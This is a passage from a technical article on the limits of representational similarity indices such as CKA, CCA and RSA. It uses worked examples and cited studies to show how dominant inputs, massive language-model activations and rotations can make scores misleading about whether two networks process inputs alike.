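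*What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information* (2024) fits a decoder to each system and measures how well the decoded signals agree. Each decoder is a weighted sum of units fitted to recover some target quantity from the system's activations. The average agreement over many targets is closely related to several existing similarity measures, so a high score means that decoders fitted separately to each system would tend to agree. In the rotation example, a decoder fitted to the variants would use axis 2 and would agree perfectly with one fitted to the tested inputs, but the model's own readout still uses axis 1.

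### CCA when a layer has more directions than inputs

CCA can also reach 1 for two systems with nothing in common. After centering, a unit's activations on $n$ inputs are a list of $n$ numbers that add up to zero. The first $n-1$ numbers determine the last, so at most $n-1$ such lists can be linearly independent. If a layer has $n-1$ units whose lists are linearly independent, weighted combinations of those units can produce every list that adds up to zero, including all the lists in the other system. Every CCA coefficient is then 1, provided the other system's activations vary at all.

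Three inputs are enough to show this. Suppose one system has two units with activations (−1, 0, 1) and (1, −2, 1), and another has a single unit with activations (5, −4, −1). Adding −3 times the first list to 2 times the second gives exactly (5, −4, −1), so this weighted sum has a correlation of 1 with the other system's unit. Such weights exist for any three numbers that add up to zero.

The layers of a large language model commonly have thousands of units, so with 1,000 tested prompts, a developer could replace one system's activations with random numbers and still get a CCA of 1. Replacing a single prompt's row with anything else would not change the score either.

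Adding inputs reduces the problem gradually. For two systems of $d$ units each with unrelated random activations on $n$ inputs, the squared CCA coefficients average about $d/n$. With 1,000 units and 2,000 inputs, the average is still 0.5. Discarding low-variance directions first, as SVCCA does, helps only if the number of directions kept is far smaller than the number of inputs.

### How much a layer can lose before the score reacts

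A similarity index should ignore differences that don't matter (specificity) and react to those that do (sensitivity). *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (Ding, Denain and Steinhardt, 2021) introduces tests of both and uses them to compare CKA, CCA variants and the orthogonal Procrustes distance. The Procrustes distance rotates one activation matrix to fit the other as closely as possible and measures the remaining difference. The language models in the paper were versions of BERT (2018), so the numbers are now mainly of historical interest.

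The specificity test used five pairs of BERT models that differed only in their random initialization. A good index should give corresponding layers of such a pair a high similarity. Under PWCCA, the weighted version of CCA, layer 7 of one network was further from layer 7 of the other than from any layer of its own network. CKA did better, placing the two seventh layers closer to each other than to layer 4 or layer 10. The Procrustes distance distinguished layers that were at least four or five layers apart.

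To test sensitivity, the researchers removed information from BERT's last layer by deleting its principal components, the directions in which its activations vary, one at a time, starting with those of least variance. At each stage they trained a probe, a simple classifier that takes the layer's activations as input, to judge whether a sentence was positive or negative. They counted an index as reacting once the reduced layer was further from the original, by that index, than the same layer in a network trained from a different starting point.

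| Index | Components deleted before it reacted | Probe accuracy at that point |
|---|---|---|
| PWCCA | About 55% | 75% |
| Procrustes distance | About 85% | 70% |
| CKA | 97% | 63% |

The probe started at 80 percent accuracy, and guessing would give 50 percent. By the time CKA reacted, the probe had lost more than half of its advantage over guessing.

CKA is slow to respond to changes because it gives so much weight to the directions with the largest variance. Suppose a layer's activations spread ten times as far along one direction as along another. The kernel matrix contains products of activations, and CKA multiplies those products again, so the first direction gets 10,000 times the weight of the second. Inputs with large activations gain weight in the same way. If we delete the second direction entirely, CKA between the original and the reduced layer is still 0.99995, even though a later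 unit that depends only on that direction now receives no signal.

Ding and colleagues point out that CCA's coefficients, by contrast, don't change however much each direction grows or shrinks, as long as none shrinks to zero. CCA therefore counts noise in a minor direction as heavily as a major feature, which may explain its poor result on the specificity test.

Ding and colleagues also checked whether similarity scores computed on familiar data predict how models differ on unfamiliar data. They used 100 existing BERT models, fine-tuned on the same sentence pairs with different random seeds. On a test set designed to expose shortcuts in judging sentence pairs, the models' accuracy ranged from 0 to nearly 60 percent. Ding and colleagues then measured each model's distance from the most accurate one, using only familiar sentences. The rank correlation between that distance and the gap in accuracy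 on the test set was 0.57 for PWCCA, 0.55 for Procrustes and 0.46 for CKA.

The correlations were much weaker in their other experiments, at 0.24 or less on two further language tests and 0.06 or less on corrupted images. Like the result of Morcos and colleagues, the correlations concern average accuracy and don't show which inputs a model fails on.

### High scores from different computations

Two systems can arrange inputs similarly while using different features, if those features vary together. In *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis*, Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues (2022) trained image classifiers in a way that let them know which features each one used. They trained one on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, and others on copies of the pictures in which the position of a single marked pixel indicated the class.

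In one version, the researchers placed the ten pixel positions so that the distances between them followed the distances between classes in the normal network's activations. This network classified marked pictures perfectly but did no better than chance on unmarked ones, so it had learned to use the pixel and little else. On marked pictures, its RSA score with the normal network was about as high as the score between two normally trained networks, but on unmarked pictures it was low.

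If the tested set consisted of pictures marked with the pixel, a developer would see perfect accuracy and a very high RSA score with a trusted network. The first unmarked picture from a user would then get an essentially random label. RSA does not reliably detect this problem because it compares only distances between inputs, and the pixel produces nearly the same distances as the objects in the pictures.

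When the researchers placed the pixels so that the distances didn't correspond, the RSA score fell sharply, although the network relied on the pixel just as much. The score therefore depended on the geometry of the pixel positions, not on whether the networks used the same features.

A further experiment gives partial evidence against the objection that the researchers arranged the pixels to get this result. It used pictures of faces, bodies and objects, and placed the pixels according to the ordinary hierarchy of categories, with animate classes near one another and faces near other faces. The positions didn't depend on any measurements from human visual cortex, the system used for comparison. Networks that relied on the pixel still matched the brain recordings as well as normal networks did, while random positions gave a lower score.

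Many features of natural images follow the same hierarchy. For example, dogs resemble cats more than they resemble aeroplanes in shape, colour and texture. Dujmović and colleagues consider such coincidences likely in common datasets, but they do not claim to have found one behind any published score. They compared their networks using RSA, but the same reasoning should apply to CKA, which also depends only on similarities between pairs of inputs.

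Networks can also reach the same answers from the same inputs with differently organised units. Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment*, trained small networks to recognise MNIST handwritten digits. Twenty baseline networks learned only to classify. Another 20 had an extra term in the training objective that pushed units with the same preferred digit to respond alike, which made the units more specialised. Both groups reached about 98.5 percent accuracy.

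| Measurement | Baseline networks | Specialised networks |
|---|---|---|
| CKA, relative to baseline | 0.976 | 0.976 |
| RSA, relative to baseline | 0.958 | 0.961 |
| Overlap between the units that contribute to different digits | 0.463 | 0.407 |
| Accuracy on heavily blurred digits | 31.8% | 28.2% |

CKA and RSA did not distinguish the groups. The overlap figures come from the last hidden layer and indicate that the specialised networks relied on more separate sets of units for each digit. These networks also did slightly worse on blurred digits, so a difference that the indices missed affected behaviour outside ordinary conditions. This is modest evidence of a practical risk, because the networks are small, the gap is under four percentage points, and both groups did badly on the blurred images.

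The indices miss such differences because they compare the rows of the activation matrix, which show how inputs lie relative to one another. Specialisation concerns the columns, which show how each unit responds across inputs, and a rotation can mix the columns without changing the relations between rows. Bertram and colleagues propose also comparing how the units are arranged, using Gromov–Wasserstein similarity, which was 0.958 for the baseline networks and 0.502 for the specialised ones. This measure can reveal that two populations of units are organised differently, but it also summarises the whole set of inputs.

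In recordings from mouse retina and visual cortex, Bertram and colleagues found that a well-chosen subset of about 5 percent of the neurons scored close to the maximum on RSA and CKA when compared with the full population. A high score therefore constrains the activity of the other 95 percent very little. If the processing of a new input depends on some of those neurons, a high score is not evidence that the input is processed like the tested ones.

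### How far representation and function can separate

The experiments above are individual cases. Braun and colleagues worked out the full range of possibilities for a network with two layers of weights, $W_1$ and $W_2$, and no nonlinearity. Many settings of these weights fit the same training data equally well. The researchers sorted these solutions by what they minimize besides training error, and derived how the hidden layer can arrange the inputs in each case.

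| Type of solution | What it minimizes besides training error | Similarities between inputs in the hidden layer |
|---|---|---|
| General | Nothing | Almost arbitrary |
| Least-squares | The size of the combined map $W_2W_1$ | Almost arbitrary |
| Minimum representation norm | The size of the hidden activations and of $W_2$ | Fixed by the training data |
| Minimum weight norm | The size of $W_1$ and $W_2$ | Fixed by the training data, usually at different values |

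For the first two types, the researchers could arrange the hidden representations of the training items in the shape of an elephant without changing the network's outputs on those items. In a nonlinear network with 1,024 hidden units, they also rearranged the activations on 1,024 digits into a picture of two elephants without changing the predicted class of any training image.

RSA scores involving either of the first two types varied unpredictably across the possible solutions, whether or not the two networks computed the same function. Scores between networks of the last two types were stable, because the training data determine the similarities. However, a minimum-representation-norm network and a minimum-weight-norm network did not score perfectly even when they computed the same function.

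If two networks share $W_1$ but have different $W_2$, every index is 1 at the hidden layer, even though their outputs can differ on every input. This matters when a developer compares two checkpoints at one layer, since fine-tuning may have changed the layers after it.

The results also suggest that RSA deserves more trust when a network is robust to random changes in its weights. This robustness forces the network into the minimum-representation-norm solutions, one of the two types with fixed similarities. Good performance on new data and robustness to noisy inputs do not force a network into either type. Training methods that favour small weights or activations may also push networks towards fixed similarities, but Braun and colleagues treat this as a tendency that a researcher has to justify in each case. Their exact results hold only for linear networks, and the evidence for nonlinear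 ones comes from examples.

### When similar representations guarantee similar function

Other researchers have proved that similar representations do imply similar function, using stronger definitions than a high CKA. Almudévar and Ortega (2026), in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, call two representations of an input similar if each contains exactly the same information about it. In symbols, with $X$ for the input and $Z_1$ and $Z_2$ for the representations,

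$$I(X;Z_2\mid Z_1)=I(X;Z_1\mid Z_2)=0.$$

The first quantity is what $Z_2$ would add to our knowledge of $X$ if we already knew $Z_1$, and the second is what $Z_1$ would add if we already knew $Z_2$. When both are zero, the two representations are equally useful for any task whose correct answer depends only on the input, because the answer is a function of $X$, and representations that are equally informative about $X$ are equally informative about any function of it.

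A practical version limits the ways to extract the information, for example to linear maps. A permitted map must then recover each representation exactly from the other, and applying one permitted map after another must also give a permitted map. Almudévar and Ortega tested the prediction on 12,459 pairs of layers from 58 image networks using model stitching, in which a fitted map connects the early layers of one network to the later layers of another. As recoverability approached 1, the probability that the combined network kept more than 95 percent of the original accuracy also approached 1.

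A CKA of 0.97 doesn't meet the conditions of the theorem, because the definition requires exact recovery over the whole distribution of inputs, while CKA measures approximate agreement on a sample. Recoverability by rotation and rescaling did account for 94 percent of the variance in CKA, though only in fully connected image networks, and the researchers describe CKA as an empirical proxy. The accuracy in the stitching experiment is also an average over images.

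In the rotation example, even exact similarity would not show that the model processes the variants like the tested inputs. If we treat each tested input and its variant as two representations of the same thing, they satisfy the definition, because the value on either axis determines the value on the other. The theorem then implies that some readout would work as well for the variants as the existing one does for the tested inputs. That readout is on axis 2, but the model doesn't use it.

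*Contravariance Theory* reaches a stronger conclusion about individual units in two networks whose activations match up to an affine map (a linear map plus a shift) in two successive layers. If the task is hard enough to need the nonlinearity of every unit in the earlier layer, those units must match one to one, apart from rescaling. If the task needs only $m$ of the layer's $d$ units, at least a fraction $m/d$ of them must match.

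With ReLU, a common nonlinearity that passes on positive values and replaces negative ones with zero, a unit's response has a kink where its input crosses zero. If the second network's units were rotated mixtures of the first's, their kinks would occur at different inputs. An affine map cannot move or remove a kink, so the next layers of the two networks would no longer match.

A second theorem assumes a match only in the final layer and extends it back through the earlier layers. It applies to minimal networks, whose layers contain no redundant units, and it can fail on a set of weight settings with zero volume. The paper argues that real networks may use a moderate or large share of their units, but it leaves measuring that share to future work. It is also unknown whether training tends to avoid the exceptional weight settings.

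CKA can supply the starting assumption only when it is extremely close to 1. For two layers with a CKA of $c$ on the sampled inputs, the paper bounds the root-mean-square error that remains after the best shift, rotation and rescaling:

$$\text{error}\le(2r)^{1/4}\,\lVert K\rVert_F^{1/2}\,(1-c)^{1/4}.$$

Here $K$ is the second layer's centered kernel matrix divided by the number of inputs, and $r$ is at most the total number of units in the two layers. If both layers have the same width, $r$ takes its largest value, and the second layer's activations vary equally in all directions, then the bound is $\sqrt2\,(1-c)^{1/4}$ times the typical size of the activations. In that case, a CKA of 0.97 guarantees only that the error is below 59 percent of that size. To guarantee an error under 1 percent, CKA would have to be within about 2.5 billionths of 1. The bound describes the worst case, so the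 actual error may be far smaller, and the paper proves a better rate under further conditions on the kernel matrices.

A low CKA doesn't rule out the match either. Two networks can compute the same function from the same features, $f$ and $g$, but duplicate their units differently. The first has $M$ copies of the unit for $f$ and one for $g$, the second has one for $f$ and $M$ for $g$, and each divides the outgoing weights among the copies. If the features are uncorrelated and have equal variance, CKA is $2M/(M^2+1)$, or about 0.2 with ten copies. The paper shows how to correct for duplicates and differences of scale, but the standard index doesn't include this correction.

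If all the assumptions held, a developer could conclude that the units of two checkpoints correspond. That wouldn't resolve the rotation example, where the units already correspond because both sets of activations come from the same two units. In transformers, the architecture behind most language models, the conclusion holds within the attention and feed-forward parts of each block but not for the residual stream, the running total to which every block adds its output. CKA on residual-stream activations therefore can't establish that individual units match, however hard the task.

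## How much one input counts in the score

The shifts and rotations in the last examples changed the activations of every input. A developer may instead worry about a single prompt that the model processes differently from all the others. How much such a prompt can lower CKA depends on its weight in the sum, which we can calculate.

### CKA as a weighted sum

Row $i$ of a centered kernel matrix lists how similar input $i$ is to each input in the set, itself included. Kolling, Speicher and colleagues (2023), in *Pointwise Representational Similarity*, compare two systems on a single input by taking the cosine between its row in one system's matrix and its row in the other's. This is the row score:

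$$s_i=\frac{K_i\cdot L_i}{\lVert K_i\rVert\,\lVert L_i\rVert}.$$

Here $K_i$ and $L_i$ are the two rows, and $\lVert\cdot\rVert$ is a row's length, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The score is 1 if the input's similarities to the others follow the same pattern in both systems, and about 0 if the two patterns are unrelated. It was published as pointwise normalized kernel alignment (PNKA). Kolling and colleagues prove that rotations and uniform rescaling don't change PNKA. They don't change CKA either.

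They also average the row scores over all inputs and report that the result is similar to CKA in experiments. An exact relation follows from the definitions, by a short piece of algebra that is our own and not theirs. The numerator of CKA adds up $K_{ij}L_{ij}$ over all pairs, and we can do this one row at a time. Row $i$ contributes $K_i\cdot L_i$, which equals $\lVert K_i\rVert\lVert L_i\rVert s_i$. Dividing by the denominator gives

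$$\mathrm{CKA}=\sum_i w_i\,s_i,\qquad w_i=\frac{\lVert K_i\rVert\,\lVert L_i\rVert}{\lVert K\rVert_F\,\lVert L\rVert_F}.$$

For systems A and B from the four-input example, where inputs 2 and 3 changed places, the terms are as follows.

| Input | Product of row lengths | Weight | Row score | Contribution to CKA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 180 | 9/20 | 0.8 | 0.36 |
| 2 | 20 | 1/20 | −0.8 | −0.04 |
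| 3 | 20 | 1/20 | −0.8 | −0.04 |
| 4 | 180 | 9/20 | 0.8 | 0.36 |

The contributions add up to 0.64, the CKA found earlier. Half of the inputs have strongly negative row scores, but together they have a tenth of the weight. The unweighted average of the four row scores is 0.

The weights sum to at most 1, by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. Their sum equals 1 only when the row lengths in one system are proportional to those in the other.

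The identity also gives a guarantee for single inputs. No row score exceeds 1, so each $w_i(1-s_i)$ is at least zero, and these terms add up to at most $1-\mathrm{CKA}$. For any one input,

$$1-s_i\le\frac{1-\mathrm{CKA}}{w_i}.$$

If CKA is exactly 1, every input in the set with a non-zero weight has a row score of 1. This guarantee can disappear when CKA is only slightly below 1. With 10,000 inputs of equal weight and a CKA of 0.97, the right-hand side is 300. Since $1-s_i$ can never exceed 2, the inequality then places no limit on any input's row score. To guarantee a row score of at least 0.9 for each of those inputs, CKA would have to be at least 0.99999.

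### When all inputs count equally

The bound describes the worst case. In an ordinary case, one system places 10,000 inputs equally far from their average and spreads them evenly over 50 dimensions. A second system puts most of them in the same positions but gives a fraction $f$ of them new positions, chosen at random and independently of the old ones.

An input that stayed in place keeps its similarities to the others that stayed, which make up a fraction $1-f$ of its row. The rest of the row no longer matches, so its row score is about $1-f$. An input that moved has a row score near 0. Every weight is about $1/n$ and a fraction $1-f$ of the inputs stayed, so

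$$\mathrm{CKA}\approx(1-f)\times(1-f)=(1-f)^2.$$

| Inputs placed independently, out of 10,000 | CKA |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9998 |
| 100 | 0.98 |
| 500 | 0.90 |

Researchers usually report CKA to two or three decimals, so rounding alone would hide the effect of one displaced prompt. The developer's score of 0.97 could occur with about 150 of 10,000 prompts displaced.

CKA is also 0.98 if every input keeps its distance from the average but turns by about 8 degrees in its own random direction. That is the same score as when 100 inputs have unrelated positions and the other 9,900 have not moved. The developer therefore cannot tell from the score whether every input changed slightly or a few changed completely, although only the second case would make it unsafe to vouch for a particular prompt.

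Running the new prompt and adding it to the set doesn't help much either. If the set already has 10,000 inputs and the new prompt's positions in the two systems are unrelated, adding it can lower CKA by about 0.0002. In a set of 20 inputs, one displaced input would lower CKA to about 0.90, which a developer might notice, but a set that small breaks one of the assumptions behind the formula.

The formula assumes that the inputs greatly outnumber the dimensions over which they spread. Otherwise the diagonal entries of the kernel matrix, which compare each input with itself, make up much of every row. These entries are large and positive in both systems whatever else has changed. For an input with unrelated positions in the two systems, the row score is about $d/(n+d)$, where $d$ is the number of dimensions. With 1,000 inputs spread evenly over 4,000 dimensions, the row score is about 0.8, and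 two unrelated systems would also have a CKA of about 0.8.

*Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) discusses this rise towards 1 for random data and uses a debiased CKA to correct it. According to *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026), an unbiased CKA value near zero indicates no more agreement than chance would produce. The debiasing corrects the zero point of the scale, but a single input among 10,000 still has about the same small share of the total.

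### When a few inputs dominate

The other assumption was that all inputs lie equally far from the average. To see what happens without it, we need to know what makes a row long. Row $i$ of the kernel matrix is the activation matrix multiplied by input $i$'s own activations, $K_i=Xx_i$. Its squared length is therefore

$$\lVert K_i\rVert^2=\sum_k\lambda_k\,(x_i\cdot e_k)^2,$$

where $e_k$ are the principal components of the activations and $\lambda_k$ is the sum of the squared activations along each. An input has a long row if it lies far from the average, and especially if it does so in a direction along which the whole set varies widely. The weight multiplies the row lengths from both systems. If one ordinary input among thousands moves twice as far from the average in both, its weight roughly quadruples.

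Dominant inputs are those whose large activations give them most of the weight. In this example, there are again 10,000 inputs. For 100 of them, the activations have length 10 and all point in one direction, which is the same in both systems. The other 9,900 have activations of length 1, which each system places at random in 50 further dimensions, independently of the other system.

| | 100 long inputs | 9,900 ordinary inputs |
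|---|---|---|
| Weight of each | 0.0097 | 0.000003 |
| Combined weight | 97% | 3% |
| Row score | 1.00 | 0.34 |
| Contribution to CKA | 0.97 | 0.01 |

CKA is 0.98, the same as with 100 displaced inputs of equal weight, even though the systems agree on 1 percent of the inputs here instead of 99 percent. If we delete the 100 long inputs, CKA falls to about 0.005.

The ordinary inputs have a row score of 0.34 even though their positions in the two systems are unrelated. This is because each ordinary input's row includes its similarities to the long inputs, and after centering it has the same slightly negative similarity to every long input in both systems. So dominant inputs can raise the row scores of other inputs as well as the total score.

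This happens in trained networks. In *On the Origins of the Block Structure Phenomenon in Neural Network Representations*, Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2022) set out to explain a pattern found the year before in very deep or very wide image classifiers. On a heatmap of CKA between every pair of layers, a long run of consecutive layers appeared as a bright block because they all had very high similarity to one another. Inside the block, a single principal component accounted for most of the variance.

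Nguyen and colleagues measured how far each test image lay along that component. Most values were small, but a few images had values orders of magnitude above the median, and they were the same images in layer after layer. These images also had activations that were far longer than typical and pointed in similar directions, like the 100 long inputs above.

The dominant images shared simple visual features. In one 164-layer network trained on CIFAR-10, they all had blue backgrounds, and in a network that differed only in its random initialization, they had white ones. Plain blue images activated the first network's layers even more strongly than the images they came from. In a network trained on microscope images of tissue, a clear pink background had this effect.

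The researchers then recomputed CKA without the most dominant images. Removing 10 percent of the images made the block disappear in all three training runs they examined of the 164-layer network, and in one run removing 1 percent was enough. The high similarity between those layers had come from a small minority of images, and from their background colour rather than the objects the network had to classify.

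A developer who compared two of those layers in 2022 would have seen a CKA close to 1 that depended on only a few of the tested images. The networks were image classifiers that were large relative to their training data, and smaller ones did not have dominant images. Randomly changing the colours of the training images also made the block much weaker. Dominant images can therefore arise without anyone arranging it, though they did not arise in every network.

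Changing the kernel used in CKA only partly solves the problem. Nguyen and colleagues tried kernels based on distance and on cosine similarity, and all were sensitive to the difference between dominant and ordinary images, though the blocks were most pronounced with the linear kernel. A cosine kernel ignores the length of an input's activation vector, but the dominant images' activation vectors also shared a direction.

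*RL's Razor* (2025) describes a variant called CKNNA, which counts a pair of inputs only if they are near neighbours of each other in both systems. This removes the influence of distant pairs. But an input with entirely different neighbours in the two systems has no pairs left to count, so in the paper's formula it drops out of both the numerator and the denominator, and the systems can still get a perfect score.

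### Very large activations in language models

Language models have a more extreme source of dominance. They process text as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each token has its own activations in every layer. Researchers often compute CKA for these models with one row per token.

*Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) measures the length of these activations in models with 410 million to 120 billion parameters. In most models, the first token is a marker placed at the beginning of the text. In the middle layers of the six models that the paper compares layer by layer, this token's activations grew in length by factors of about 1,000 to 10,000.

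The paper proves that the largest singular value of the activation matrix, $\sigma_1$, satisfies $\sigma_1^2\ge M$, where $M$ is the squared length of the first token's row. This singular value measures how far the activations extend along their main direction. It also proves that when $M$ far exceeds the sum of the other rows' squared lengths, nearly all of the matrix lies along one direction. In a 410-million-parameter model, the measured values matched this prediction almost exactly in the relevant layers.

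Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues tested the cause by removing one layer's contribution to the first token in Llama-3-8B. The token's activations then stayed at most twice as long as those of the other tokens, and the activation matrix no longer collapsed towards a single direction.

The identity lets us estimate the effect on CKA, which their analysis does not cover. Suppose there are 1,000 tokens, and the opening marker has an activation of length 1,000 while the rest have length 1. Suppose also that two systems agree on the opening marker but place the other 999 tokens independently in 50 dimensions. The opening marker then has 99.9 percent of the weight, and CKA differs from 1 by only about two parts in 100 million, even though the systems agree on no other token.

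Other tokens can dominate too. *Systematic Outliers in Large Language Models* (2025) reports very large activations on starting tokens and on tokens with little meaning, such as full stops and underscores. In *Demystifying Singular Defects in Large Language Models* (2025), the average angle between any two tokens with extremely long activations was only 3.1 degrees. This is close to the case of the 100 inputs that share a direction, and on a set containing these tokens, CKA would mostly compare punctuation and opening markers.

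In *LastOPD*, Yang, Fang and colleagues (2026) studied how to train a small language model to imitate a larger one. Before training, they calculated linear CKA between the layers of the small model, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, and those of the larger one, Qwen3-4B, using 200 texts of up to 512 tokens.

The middle layers of the two models reached a CKA of 0.99, but on MATH-500, a set of competition-style mathematics problems, the small model scored 24.5 percent and the large one 82.9 percent. Yang and colleagues traced the high similarity to a few units with very large activations. In each of the five models they surveyed, the most active unit was on average 32 to 83 times as active as the median unit.

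They also removed the most active 1 percent of units from each model. This changed the pattern of similarity between layers, and the similarity between the two final layers was only 0.38. The effect was clearer with a related measure, the cosine between one model's activations and a fitted projection of the other's, which fell from 0.88 to 0.29 after the same units were removed.

These units are dominant columns of the activation matrix, whereas dominant inputs are rows. The two probably overlap here, because *Systematic Outliers* finds that very large activations occur in particular units on particular tokens. Yang and colleagues did not separate the two. The difference in mathematical ability could also arise in later layers, so their result doesn't prove that the middle layers worked differently. It does show that two language models can have a CKA of 0.99 and still behave very differently,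 and that a few units can produce most of such a score.

*All Bark and No Bite* (2021) found the same concentration earlier in language models, using cosine similarity. Between one and five units drove the variation in similarity between tokens, yet the model's behaviour did not depend mainly on those units. The paper recommends rescaling every unit to a common range before measuring similarity, which makes the units count equally. However, an input that is unusual in many units at once would still have a long row.

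A developer comparing whole prompts would probably use one row per prompt, for example by averaging the activations of its tokens. The very long token is then part of every row's average. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) reports that such averages had a cosine similarity of about 1.000 for almost any two words, including random pairs, until the researchers excluded the first token.

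CKA first centers the activations, which removes whatever all the prompts have in common. But averaging divides the first token's activation by the number of tokens in the prompt, so a first token with norm 1,000 adds 100 to the average of a ten-token prompt and 50 to that of a twenty-token prompt, while the other tokens contribute about 1. Centering doesn't remove this difference. Because both systems received prompts of the same lengths, both would show this difference, and CKA would largely measure that similarity. Excluding the first token before averaging avoids the problem, as long as no other token in the prompt has an equally large norm.

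How much this applies depends on the model and on the tokens in the set. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) finds activations of around 8,000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B, where one or two principal components account for 50 to 90 percent of the variance in the middle layers. In Llama-3-8B, the largest values are only 30 to 40, and hundreds of components are needed to account for the same share of the variance. Yet Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues find first-token activations with very large norms in almost every layer of Llama-3-8B. The two studies may have collected activations at different positions in the text.

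*A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) reports that the very large activations in Gemma-7B and two Gemma-2 models vanished when the researchers left out the opening marker, and that those in three Gemma-3 models became much smaller. The same model can therefore have dominant rows in one developer's matrix and none in another's, depending on whether each developer included the marker.

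A developer can check whether a few inputs dominate the score, because computing the weights requires no more information than computing CKA. If the weights add up to about 1, dividing 1 by the sum of their squares gives an effective number of inputs. In the example with 100 long inputs, this number is about 106 out of 10,000.

### Low scores for unchanged processing

Dominant inputs can also lower the score. A different group of images dominated in each of the networks with blue and white backgrounds, so the layers inside the block were very similar within each network but very dissimilar across the two.

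Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, worked out how far CKA can fall in this way. They start with a set of centered activations and make a copy. In the copy they leave a subset $S$ in place and move all the other inputs by the same distance $c$ in the same direction. As $c$ grows, the linear CKA between the original and the copy approaches

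$$\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}\cdot\frac{\lVert\text{mean of }S\rVert^2}{\text{mean squared length of all inputs}}\cdot\sqrt{\mathrm{PR}}.$$

Here $\rho$ is the fraction of inputs in $S$. PR is the participation ratio, an estimate of how many dimensions the activations occupy. It equals the number of dimensions if they all have the same variance, and is smaller if a few dimensions account for most of the variance.

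The theorem still holds if $S$ is a single input. Because CKA centers the activations, moving every other input one way has the same effect on the score as moving that input the opposite way. If the input's squared length is average, CKA's limit is $\sqrt{\mathrm{PR}}/(n-1)$. With 10,000 inputs and a participation ratio (PR) of 25, the limit is $5/9{,}999$, or about 0.0005. So CKA can be nearly zero even when 9,999 of the inputs have identical activations in both systems.

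This happens because no input has a large share of the kernel matrix's length in both systems. In the copy, the moved input's row has nearly all of the length, while in the original each row has only about a hundredth. An input's weight is the product of its two shares. The weights of all 10,000 inputs add up to only about 0.02, so CKA could not exceed about 0.02 even if every row score were 1.

The theorem gives a limit, and the score gets near it only when the input moves a long way. For 10,000 inputs of length 1, spread evenly over 25 dimensions, we can calculate the effect of moving one input in a direction perpendicular to all the others.

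| Distance moved by one input | CKA |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.999 |
| 50 | 0.62 |
| 100 | 0.20 |
| 1,000 | 0.0025 |

Davari and colleagues found the same in the activations of a trained image classifier. Moving the activation of one CIFAR-10 image out of 10,000 lowered CKA drastically, but only once it had moved what they call a relatively high distance. In language models, activations 1,000 times the usual length are common on the first token, so the case in the bottom row of the table is a realistic risk if one system has such a token and the other doesn't.

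Such a move need not change what the network does. If the next layer's weights are all zero along the direction of the move, that layer computes the same output as before. Davari and colleagues also prove that one can move a whole class of inputs far away without disturbing the boundary that separates it from the rest. They tested this on the classifier's last hidden layer by moving a class in a direction that crossed no class boundary. CKA soon fell to about 0, although the same linear classifier labelled over 90 percent of the images correctly before and after the move.

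In a further experiment, they retrained a CIFAR-10 classifier to keep its outputs while changing the CKA between its layers. Accuracy was 85.9 percent for the original network, 85.5 percent for a version trained to make all its layers as similar as possible, and 85.4 percent for one trained to make them as dissimilar as possible. They could also make the heatmap of similarities resemble a Christmas tree or a carrot with almost no loss of accuracy.

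In a network with artificially high similarity, training had pushed part of a single class far away from all the other images. The training objective didn't explicitly include creating dominant inputs, but doing so raised CKA effectively. This matters if a developer trains a model partly to achieve a high similarity score. Because accuracy is an average, the experiment doesn't show that the retrained networks treated every image as before.

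Noise can lower the score even when no single input dominates it. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) derives the effect of adding strong random noise in many extra dimensions to one of two otherwise identical representations. The noise makes each input similar mainly to itself, and CKA falls to at most about $\sqrt{k/n}$, where $k$ is the number of dimensions in the clean representation and $n$ is the number of inputs. With 50 dimensions and 10,000 inputs, this bound is about 0.07, even if the noise has no effect on later layers.

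A developer who sees CKA drop after fine-tuning can't conclude that the model now processes its inputs differently, because the drop may come from a single input. Checking first how much each input counts in the score would show whether it does.

### The weight of one input in RSA and CCA

One input appears in $n-1$ of the $n(n-1)/2$ distances that RSA correlates, a share of $2/n$. With 10,000 inputs, that share is 0.02 percent. If a fraction $f$ of the inputs have unrelated positions and all inputs count equally, a fraction $(1-f)^2$ of the distances stay the same, and RSA is about $(1-f)^2$, like CKA.

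RSA differs from CKA in two ways that affect an input's share of the score. It leaves out each input's comparison with itself, and it subtracts the average of the remaining entries, as *Contravariance Theory* explains. The self-similarities that inflate CKA in small sets therefore do not affect RSA. But an input far from all the others has $n-1$ unusually large distances, which strongly influence a Pearson correlation. Ranking the distances before correlating them limits this influence, because the largest distance then counts as only one rank above the next.

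In CCA, an input's weight depends on its leverage, a quantity from regression analysis. The leverage of an input is between 0 and 1 and measures how strongly its own value pulls a fitted combination of units towards it. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* gives the CCA coefficients as the singular values of a whitened cross-covariance matrix, meaning one in which all directions have been rescaled to equal variance. From this we can derive a weighted sum for CCA too. Let $P=X(X^{\top}X)^{-1}X^{\top}$, let $Q$ be the same for $Y$, and let both systems have $d$ dimensions. Then

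$$\frac1d\sum_k\rho_k^2=\frac1d\sum_{i,j}P_{ij}Q_{ij}=\sum_i\frac{\sqrt{h_i\,g_i}}{d}\,\cos(P_i,Q_i).$$

The leverages $h_i$ and $g_i$ are the diagonal entries of $P$ and $Q$, and they add up to $d$ in each system. They play the role that row lengths play in CKA. An input's weight can't exceed $1/d$, however long its activations are, because stretching a direction doesn't change the input's leverage.

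The two numerical cases from earlier show how the indices differ.

| Index | 100 of 10,000 equal inputs displaced | 100 long inputs agree, 9,900 unrelated |
|---|---|---|
| CKA | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| RSA, squared distances, Pearson correlation | 0.98 | above 0.999 |
| RSA, rank correlation | 0.98 | 0.06 |
| Average squared CCA coefficient | 0.98 | 0.02 |

Ranking the distances or using CCA reveals the dominant inputs in the second case, but not the 100 displaced inputs in the first, where every index is 0.98.

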